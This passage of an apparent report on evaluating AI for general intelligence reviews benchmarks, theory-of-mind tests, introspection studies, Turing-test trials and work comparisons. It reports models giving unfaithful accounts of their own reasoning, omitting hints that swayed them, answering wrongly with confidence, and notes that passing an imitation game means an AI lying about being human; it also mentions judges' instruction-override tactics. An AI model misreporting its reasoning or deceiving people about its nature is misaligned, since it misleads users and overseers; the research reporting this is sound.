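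These gains may be overstated. Zhai's team used models' answers to find suspicious answer keys and let models propose repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. If those experts tended to trust an answer that several models agreed on, the corrected keys would favour models. Even so, small differences near the top of the table mean little, since Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5 after the corrections.

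According to the Nature paper, a very high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI.

### What models do when they don't know

Humanity's Last Exam has the system state its confidence but still gives no points for "I don't know". The benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores a wrong answer lower than an admission of ignorance. It has 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A language model writes them from academic and industry sources, so adding more is easy. In an example from *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the system must give the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but give no confidence threshold of the kind Kalai and colleagues recommend.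 Every answer comes from an existing text, so the questions test recall and restraint more than reasoning.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured whether models express doubt when nobody asks them to. About 75% of their wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for those that didn't. Doubt was therefore only a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models' wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

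The same study included questions that didn't specify what they referred to, like asking "Did she win the election?" without naming anyone. Models sometimes asked for clarification. When they answered instead, they were wrong in 52% of 471 cases, and only 27 answers first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing detail. A program counted those 27 by matching text, so it may have missed a few. A missing detail is easier to handle than a false premise, because the system can guess the detail and sometimes be right. Models that rarely notice missing details seem likely to miss some false premises too, though an examiner should test that directly.

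*AssertBench* (2025) offers a useful design for testing how models respond to pressure. It first asked each model, in neutral wording, whether 2,000 factual claims were true. It then presented the same claims in a positive and a negative framing and recorded the model's answer, explanation and confidence each time. Separating the claims a model had judged correctly in the neutral wording from the rest made it possible to tell whether a later wrong answer came from the framing or from a lack of knowledge. The models kept no memory between prompts, so the design doesn't cover an argument that lasts several turns. Newer systems have since replaced the models it tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, so an examiner would do better to reuse the method than to rely on the original scores.

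### The Winograd schema challenge

A good set of questions can stop being informative once researchers concentrate on it. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. One question asks what is too large in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the two sentences are otherwise the same, a simple rule such as choosing the nearest noun works only half the time. People find the questions easy, and Levesque thought a machine would need everyday knowledge to answer them.

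In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019, a system based on a language model had scored 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that solving the problems did not demonstrate common sense, let alone intelligence. Their conclusion carries some weight because two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped develop the challenge. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

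At a conference in 2012, another researcher asked the challenge's designers whether success at it alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Any examiner should answer that question about their own test before running it. The paired sentences remain a good idea, and the two versions of the river puzzle work in the same way. The challenge's weakness was that everyone knew what form the questions would take. In 2013, several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested that systems should also have to explain their choices. Kocijan and colleagues now think this might be a way to judge how deeply a system understands.

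### How much good answers should count

Broad knowledge is only weak evidence of general intelligence, because a model can store it without being able to do much else. Failures of recall aren't very informative either, since a general system could never have learned a particular fact.

A system's ability to recognise what it doesn't know is better evidence of general intelligence than correct answers are. Training text may contain the answer to a question, but it can't list what this particular model will fail to learn, so the system has to work that out for itself. A developer could still train a system to admit ignorance by penalising wrong answers, though it might then do so only in the subjects covered by that training. The examiner should therefore check calibration in subjects that training is unlikely to have covered. If the system is well calibrated there too, the result is much harder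 to explain as a trained habit.

Rebuilding an answer under questioning is even stronger evidence. The examiner can choose each follow-up after seeing the last reply, so nobody can prepare all the answers in advance, as in Turing's game. The system should also be able to say what would change if one of the facts were different, as in the handshake example, because a fluent explanation alone could be repeated from the training text. Follow-ups about one problem aren't independent tests, so the examiner needs to repeat the exercise in unrelated subjects, and to repeat and reword individual questions to rule out luck.

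People fail these questions too. Kalai and colleagues point out that students bluff in written exams, and a typical adult could answer very little of Humanity's Last Exam. Even specialists can overlook something. In a review of the exam's biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was 25% when a single dissenting expert could flag a question, and 18% after several reviewers and the question's author had discussed it.

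The human baseline group should therefore face the same penalties for guessing and the same pressure to change their answers as the system. If the system repeatedly fails to notice that the farmer's new boat holds everything, that is strong evidence against the claim that it matches ordinary adults when 95 out of 100 adults notice, but hardly any evidence when only 40 do.

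## Questioning the system about people, the examiner and itself

Anyone could have written about the subject of a factual question, but the details of a private person's life are unlikely to be in the training data. If Marta asks a system to help her choose a restaurant, it has to work out the answer from what she has told it, because nobody has published which evening she works late or whether her father can climb stairs.

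Personal reasoning here means the system's ability to work out what particular people believe, want and will do, to use what the examiner has told it, and to describe itself correctly. The last ability is included because the training text can't describe in advance everything a new system will do.

Training data contain a great deal about people in general, so a system might correctly guess that an elderly father prefers an early dinner without considering this particular father. The examiner therefore needs questions that a system would often get wrong if it guessed from what is typical.

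Good tests of these abilities are scarce. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues reported "large coverage gaps" in the existing tests of several areas, including social cognition (the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately) and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

### What other people believe

Psychologists have a simple way to check whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out a story with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. A child who ignores what Sally knows will point to the box. The experimenter also asks where the marble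 really is and where it was at the start, to make sure the child followed the story. Of 27 typically developing children, aged about four and a half on average, 23 passed.

This is called a false-belief task, and language models can take it in writing. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave them 40 such tasks in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others. He reported in his first draft that a November 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 93% of the tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do.

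Soon afterwards, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), by the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman, showed how fragile this success was. In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she thought the bag contained chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label, and when a friend she trusted had told her the bag contained popcorn.

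Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. A transparent bag would hardly confuse someone who considers what Sam can see. The transparent bag exposes a memorised answer, as the farmer's bigger boat does in the river puzzle.

Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), had much stricter scoring. Kosinski paired each false-belief story with three similar stories in which the person's belief was true, then added reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The model that had scored 93% now solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. If errors on the eight versions were independent, the models would have got about 82% and 96% of individual versions right. Ullman was therefore right about the model he tested, but his examples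 don't show that later models have the same weakness.

A wrong answer can also have more than one cause. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on several kinds of social question. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but did worse at recognising a faux pas, such as insulting curtains without knowing the listener has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. It had apparently worked out what the speaker knew, but had avoided committing to an answer in the original test.

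Even a system that correctly states what someone believes may fail to use that information. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM*, with 1,147 short stories. In one, a sealed can of crisps contains mould, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket checkout. Each story came with three questions, each with two possible answers.

| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Does Mary know about the mould? | 95.6% correct | 95.6% correct |
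| Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? | 49.5% | 84.1% |
| If she pays, is that reasonable? | 15.3% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o nearly always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but its predictions of what she would do were no better than chance. On the third question it did much worse than chance, which suggests it was judging Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. When the researchers reminded GPT-4o of its answer to the first question and prompted it to reason about Mary's state of mind, its score rose to 93.5% on the second question and 94.7% on the third. GPT-4o could therefore use what it had recognised about Mary's beliefs to answer the later questions, but it usually needed help. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, needed less help.

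These results come from models that developers have since replaced. GPT-6 Astra may now use the beliefs it attributes to people when predicting their actions, but its examiner should test that directly. Passing the original Sally story means little because the story appears in many textbooks, so the examiner can write new stories, each with an altered version like Ullman's. The examiner can ask what the person will do before asking what they believe, since asking about the belief first may give the system the reminder that GPT-4o needed.

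### A private history of one person

To test whether a system uses what someone has told it, the examiner can give it a long record of messages from an invented person, or from a real one who consents. The questions should depend on several details that are far apart in the record, and at least one detail should change midway.

For example, Marta writes in January that she works late on Thursdays. In February her father starts using a wheelchair. In April she mentions that her friend Lena is allergic to nuts, and in August her late shift moves from Thursday to Tuesday. Hundreds of unrelated messages come in between. In October she asks the system to book an early dinner for the three of them, and four tables are available.

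| Table | Does it suit them? | Likely reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, ground floor, nut-free kitchen | Yes | The system used all the details |
| Tuesday, ground floor, nut-free kitchen | No, Marta now works late on Tuesdays | It missed the change in August |
| Thursday, upstairs with no lift, nut-free kitchen | No, her father can't get in | It missed the wheelchair |
| Thursday, ground floor, nuts in most dishes | No, Lena can't eat there | It missed the allergy |

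Each wrong choice points to a particular mistake. A system that guesses has a one in four chance of picking the right table, but would get five such questions right in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

The examiner should then repeat the question in a new session without the August message, which makes Tuesday the right answer. A system that picks Thursday both times isn't using Marta's working hours. The examiner should also ask directly which evening she works late. If the system answers correctly but still books the wrong table, it has found the detail without applying it, much as GPT-4o did with Mary's crisps. The examiner has to check that the harness keeps the whole record.

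An examiner can also take Marta's place. The examiner talks to the system about their own life for an hour, then writes down which option they would choose in each of 100 pairs, such as two holidays or two job offers. The system predicts these choices, and so does a stranger who knows only the examiner's age and occupation. If the stranger gets 60 right and the system gets 80, the system has probably learned something about this particular person. A score of 61 would mean it had gained almost nothing from the conversation. A friend's predictions would show how accurate someone who knows the examiner well can be.

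*CL-bench Life* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, applies a similar idea on a larger scale. It has 405 tasks and 5,348 marking criteria, about 13 per task. Each task has its own background material, such as group conversations, personal archives or records of behaviour. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, one of the three categories covers fragmented information and revisions, so some tasks resemble the change in Marta's working hours.

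### OpenAI's everyday-task evaluation

In November 2026 OpenAI announced *LifeVal*, a benchmark of how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks, from finding childcare to dealing with government paperwork. The system has to give advice and also finish the task, which may mean browsing websites or filling in forms.

OpenAI's staff began with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people where they most wanted help from a personal assistant. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, a smaller group of about 100 ChatGPT users wrote down tasks and the personal context they would give the model. They also wrote the rubrics for marking the results. They had to show that they were experts or knew what a right answer looked like. For instance, someone who proposed a financial planning task was expected to have worked with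 a financial adviser for several years.

A Chinese news article, 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), describes OpenAI's paper about the test. The system has access to a user's real ChatGPT history and stored memories. In one task, it must find flights from Chicago to Geneva on a certain date, with at most one stop, and use the credit card points in the user's account. Two graders based on GPT-5.6 mark the work. One checks whether the system completed the task, and the other gives it zero if it took an illegitimate shortcut. The article's tone is sensational, and its total of 148 tasks differs from the 169 covered in OpenAI's chart.

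GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%. 박정환 (2026) took these figures from the chart for *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, and warned against reading them as the share of tasks completed. They are average rewards over several attempts at each task, and an attempt may earn partial credit. OpenAI's post doesn't define the reward exactly.

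The rise of 31 points is weak evidence that personal reasoning improved that much. OpenAI trained its models to use browsers and computers during the same period, which would raise the score even if they understood users no better. According to 新智元, GPT-5.2 was also the only model that failed tasks because it ran out of tokens, so part of the early gain may come from finishing more attempts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) reproduces an announcement in which OpenAI says it used LifeVal over the past year to "measure and improve" its models, so the scores may have risen faster than the underlying ability.

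Most of the improvement came before Astra. GPT-5.4 had reached 73.0% by March and GPT-5.6 reached 80.0% in July, so Astra added only 0.6 points. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6%, while Astra scored 82.5% at roughly twice the estimated cost per attempt. Astra's lead over its predecessor is much larger on unfamiliar puzzle games. Faults in the tasks or marking may keep good systems from scoring much higher here, or the remaining failures may involve something that better puzzle solving doesn't fix. 新智元 reports that wrong information or advice is still Astra's biggest weakness.

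The paper apparently includes an experiment that comes closer to isolating personal reasoning. When OpenAI's researchers removed the extra background supplied with the tasks, performance fell sharply. 新智元 takes this to mean that models are poor at finding the important detail in a long chat history, but that follows only if the history still contained the same details. If it didn't, the drop shows that the tasks can't be solved by guessing what a typical user would want, which is a good property in a test of this kind.

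Astra scored much higher on OpenAI's published examples than it did overall. Its scores for finding a kindergarten, organising flood volunteers, finding a home, arranging to watch a match with a distant grandmother and planning meals for a parent with diabetes average almost 96%. Outsiders can't check any of these figures, because OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks. To test the claim that a system matches ordinary adults, an examiner would also need people to do the same tasks with the same personal records. People might also score below 80% if they had to read a stranger's entire chat history before booking a flight.

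### What the system can report about itself

Self-knowledge has been part of the idea of AGI from early on. Burnell and colleagues note that the book that took Legg's term as its title described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". Simply asking a system how it works is a poor test of self-understanding, because its training data include many descriptions of how people and machines think, and its developers train it in how to talk about itself.

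*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This is a reasonable explanation of addition, but it doesn't match what the researchers saw the model do.

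An examiner can check a system's account of itself by asking it to predict its own answers. The examiner describes a prompt and asks, for instance, what the second letter of the system's reply would be. In a separate session, the system answers that prompt. The examiner then compares the accuracy of the system's predictions with that of an outside predictor, a person or another model that has studied many of the system's past answers. If the outside predictor does equally well, the system may know nothing about itself that others couldn't learn by watching it.

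Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *Looking Inward*. They trained Meta's Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour from the same examples. On new questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall. Llama had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, such as predicting something about a longer answer.

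However, GPT-4o is very different from Llama, and a more similar model might have predicted Llama better. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) used a stricter comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. They therefore found no sign of privileged access. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they didn't train the models to predict themselves, so both results could be correct if self-prediction has to be learned.

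Experimenters can also create a state in the model, so they know what a correct report would be. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose risky options in economic decisions, using examples that never mentioned risk. The model then described itself with words such as "bold". This shows that a model can report a trained tendency that nobody has described to it, but not how it does so, because training on risky choices might make such words more likely without the model inspecting its own tendencies.

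In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey manipulated the model's internal state more directly. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's internal activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, which is too rarely for its reports about its own states to be reliable. In the successful cases, it reported something unusual before the concept had appeared in its answer, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Lucky guesses are unlikely, because the concept could have been almost anything.

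Reports of reasons can be just as incomplete. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. An examiner can easily repeat this test on a newer system because it requires no access to the model's internal activity.

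People often fail to report their reasons too. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. So if a system failed to mention a hint that influenced its answer, that would be weak evidence that it falls short of ordinary adults. It would be stronger evidence if the system couldn't predict its own simple choices but people in the baseline group could predict theirs.

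## Comparing the system blind with people, in conversation and at work

An examiner who questions a system directly knows that it is a machine, which can affect the verdict. One examiner may see understanding in a fluent answer that another dismisses as imitation. In a blind comparison, the examiner receives unlabelled answers or finished work from a system and from people, so any preference must come from the material itself.

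### What Turing proposed

Turing's imitation game, from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), is the oldest proposal of this kind. In the original game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, while the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. Most researchers now use a simpler version in which the judge exchanges messages with one person and one machine, and both claim to be the person.

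Written questions can cover almost any field of human activity, and they leave out appearance and physical strength, which Turing considered irrelevant. His sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In one, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the judge gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended the mistake, the judge would immediately recognize a machine that gave perfect sums in an instant.

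Turing drew a much stronger conclusion from a machine's success in the imitation game than from its failure. He considered the objection that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it would play badly. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. His argument gives an examiner no reason to conclude that a machine that loses can't think.

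He also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, not the criterion for passing. Fooling 30% of judges is much easier than being indistinguishable from a person. In June 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 33% of the judges at one event, and the organiser announced that it had passed. The boy's age and nationality gave judges a reason to excuse the chatbot's clumsy English and ignorance.

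*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant the imitation game as an illustration within a broader argument. Practical "Turing tests" became common only in the early 1990s, with a competition Hugh Loebner founded. If the paper is right, an examiner can't rely on Turing's authority to decide what a pass is worth, and needs evidence about which systems pass and how.

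### The trials by Jones and Bergen

In a series of controlled trials reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then pick the human. A judge who guesses will be right half the time. In some earlier studies, the judge talked to a single partner and then decided whether it was human, but such a judge may be too trusting or too suspicious of everyone.

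The first two trials involved 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had only eight messages. The software delayed the machine's replies so that players couldn't identify it by its speed.

The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and included useful background such as recent news. The persona version also told it to behave like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, some judges got ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

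| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people were. This can happen because judges compare both partners with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and some people don't behave as judges expect people to.

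Five minutes is very short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third trial in which all 396 games lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%, both with the same persona, and ELIZA in 17%. Llama had scored 65% with Prolific workers in the shorter games, but chance could explain a drop of that size, so the extra ten minutes gave judges little or no help against Llama. The trial can't show how GPT-4.5 would have done in the longer games.

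Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its share of wins isn't significantly below 50%. By this standard, Llama's 45% with the undergraduates was a pass, since a system that wins half the time could easily win only 49 of 108 games. But the result is compatible with a true rate as low as 36%. A smaller trial would be even easier to pass because its results would be less certain. An examiner can avoid this by deciding beforehand how far below 50% still counts as equal, then running enough games to rule out a lower rate. About 400 games would estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points.

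*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has since passed in Finland too. It concludes that a pass in one setting does not show how the model did it or whether it would pass in other social settings. The American results already suggest such differences, since undergraduates, who could ask each other about slang and lunch spots on campus, identified the machines more often than Prolific workers did.

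### What the persona result implies

GPT-4.5 had the same weights under both sets of instructions. A few lines about slang and shyness raised its score from 36% to 73%, but they can't have improved its reasoning, so the game must depend heavily on manner.

The scores at the bottom of the table support the same conclusion. GPT-4o and ELIZA did about equally well, although GPT-4o could translate, write programs and answer exam questions, while ELIZA mostly turned people's sentences back into questions. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

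Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style, such as a typing error.

Jones and Bergen defend the persona by arguing that every machine needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail for a trivial reason, such as revealing that it is an AI. They add that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model has to seem more human than the real person in the same game. Both points are fair. The persona brought out GPT-4.5's existing ability to play a consistent character in front of a suspicious stranger. But this ability is fairly specific, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the game may measure humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. They also wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received the same advice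 to act like a slangy, introverted 19-year-old, which a future trial could easily check.

A pass in this game would hardly change the odds that a new system is general. Few people would call Llama 3.1, released in 2024, generally intelligent. If systems like it usually pass, the likelihood ratio for a pass is close to 1.

### A longer test with expert judges

Matthew Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), describes a much harder version of the game. "Long" means the AI talks to the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and human participants are experts on current AI and the ways it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges do their best to identify the machine, while the human participants do their best to prove they are human.

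These conditions address several weaknesses of the shorter trials. Experts would be unlikely to spend two hours on small talk, and they would know the tactics that accompanied the best results in Jones and Bergen's games. Judges there were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told. However, these tactics may not have caused the judges' success, and it is unclear how much expertise would help. Judges who knew more about language models did no better than the rest, though none of them had been recruited as experts.

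The conversation is harder, but the pass rule is surprisingly lenient. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, a fifth is one person. The AI therefore passes if at least half of the judges place it above any one of the five. Suppose ten judges each rank all six candidates from most to least human:

| How the ten judges rank the AI | Judges who place it above at least one person | Result |
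|---|---|---|
| All ten place it fifth of six | 10 | Pass |
| Five place it first and five place it last | 5 | Pass |
| Four place it first and six place it last | 4 | Fail |

In the first case, the AI passes even though every judge ranked four of the five people as more human. In the last case, it fails even though four judges ranked it as the most human. The rule only requires that judges can't reliably pick the AI as the least human candidate. If judges ranked everyone at random, each would have a one-in-six chance of placing the AI last, and the AI would pass about 99.8% of the time.

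One unconvincing person could also decide the result. If four of five participants are obviously human and the other writes stiff, evasive replies, the AI only has to do better than that one person. With six participants, it would have to beat two, because a fifth of six is 1.2, which rounds up. An examiner who adopts this rule should use a larger group and publish how each person ranked.

In October 2025, the median forecast of 175 people on Metaculus was that an AI would first pass this test on 10 May 2029. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033. In an earlier copy of the question, with 171 forecasters, the date was December 2028, so the forecast had moved about five months later.

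Forecasters were more confident about a similar test from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about it in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 of them gave an AI an 85% chance of passing by then.

In a newer forecast, from October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 8 November 2030. The requirements include passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and having general robotic abilities, so we can't infer from this date when forecasters now expect a machine to pass the Turing test alone.

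### Block's look-up table

Even a two-hour conversation shows the judges only what a system writes, not how it produces the words. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever the judge sends a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the same exchange and sends the next line. It would pass the test, but all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who compiled the conversations. Block concluded that intelligent behaviour is not enough to make something intelligent, because how the behaviour is produced also matters.

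The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose a judge has 1,000 sensible messages to choose from at each turn, which is a very low estimate. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, the judge would send about 88 messages in two hours. The table would need replies for 1,000⁸⁸, or 10²⁶⁴, conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that passes must work out most of its replies by a method that needs far less storage. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made a similar argument in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007).

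This doesn't refute Block, whose argument is about what intelligence is and requires only that such a machine be possible. But it is a good reply for an examiner, who tests machines that exist. It also gives a reason to prefer long tests. In a typical five-minute game, the judge sent about four messages. On the same assumption, a table for that game would need a trillion replies, which a large data centre could store.

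The reply rules out a complete table, but not a system that combines an enormous memory with a limited ability to adapt what it remembers, which is the narrow system a developer has reason to worry about. Such a system might handle two hours of ordinary conversation quite well, so the judges have to steer towards subjects where adapting old text doesn't help. They could use the altered puzzles and invented personal histories from the earlier stages of questioning.

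### Why a failure says little

A generally intelligent system could easily lose the imitation game by being too good at something. Jones and Bergen found that judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a partner to be human because the partner lacked knowledge any AI should have. To pass, a strong system has to hide most of its knowledge, slow down its answers and make a few believable mistakes.

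To pass, the system also has to lie if a judge asks directly whether it is human, as judges did in 19% of games. A system trained never to deny being an AI will lose as soon as the judge asks, whatever else it can do, and many developers would want that result.

One way around the problem is to set an exam, in which the system can answer as well as it can instead of feigning ignorance. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a question on a prediction market, describes a two-hour exam for a machine and three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science. Three expert interviewers choose questions to favour the students, and everyone may use the internet. However, graduate students at leading universities are a far higher standard than ordinary adults, and the exam covers only academic subjects.

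### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Comparing the system's work with people's also removes the need for deception, and it comes closer to what most customers want to know. The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed such a test in January 2026. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he objected that simulated typing errors had helped programs fool judges in the Loebner competition, perhaps more than intelligence did.

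In the Turing-AGI Test, the candidate is either an AI or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and the video-calling program Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

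The secrecy makes it hard to train a system for the test, as in Armstrong's proposal for unannounced problems. The training period also lets the judge watch the system learn a job and respond to criticism, which the imitation game doesn't allow.

A contributor to a discussion of *The Batch*, Ng's newsletter, doubted that a judge could ever design work that was truly new. Any office task relies on software, instructions and procedures that are common in training data, so a system might succeed by recombining patterns it had seen. But people also learn a new job largely by recombining things they already know. If a system can do this in whatever job the judge picks, it has most of what an employer means by general ability. The objection is stronger against the claim that a system can learn something completely unfamiliar, which would need a different test.

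A larger problem is that Ng's proposal doesn't say how many jobs the candidate must do. A system that can do nine out of ten remote jobs would pass a test on one randomly chosen job 90% of the time, but would pass tests on all of twenty such jobs only about 12% of the time. The test also needs several professionals for each job, because one person might be unusually good or have a bad week. Twenty jobs of three days each, with three professionals per job, would take 180 days of skilled work, so a serious version would be expensive.

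### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI published in September 2025, is a cheaper comparison of professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with the files a worker would need. Another expert in the same occupation compares the AI's product with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and decides whether one is better. Somebody suggested a similar blind reading for the writing tasks in the Marcus and Brundage bet.

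The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led the original results with 47.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Developers have since released stronger models.

Taken at face value, GPT-5.4's score of 83% means that experts usually preferred its work to that of their colleagues, at least on clearly described tasks that end with one delivery. It doesn't mean that the AI is 83% of the way to matching the experts. If two equally good professionals competed and 10% of their comparisons ended in ties, each would win or tie 55% of the time, and GPT-5.4 scored well above that.

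Blinding may not have worked perfectly, because an expert who often uses AI could recognise its style. An examiner can check this by having the experts also guess which product came from the AI. If the AI wins much more or less often when they guess correctly, knowing the source has probably affected their judgement.

The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, was published in October 2025, and AI systems scored far lower on it. It contains 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. Unlike GDPval's experts, they know which version is the freelancer's. The best AI agent in the original results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

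GPT-5 took both tests, so differences between models can't explain the gap between its two scores.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 occupations | 240 whole freelance projects |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Animations, 3D models, building plans, audio, games |
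| Success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | A client would accept the whole project |
| GPT-5's score | 38.8% | 1.7% |

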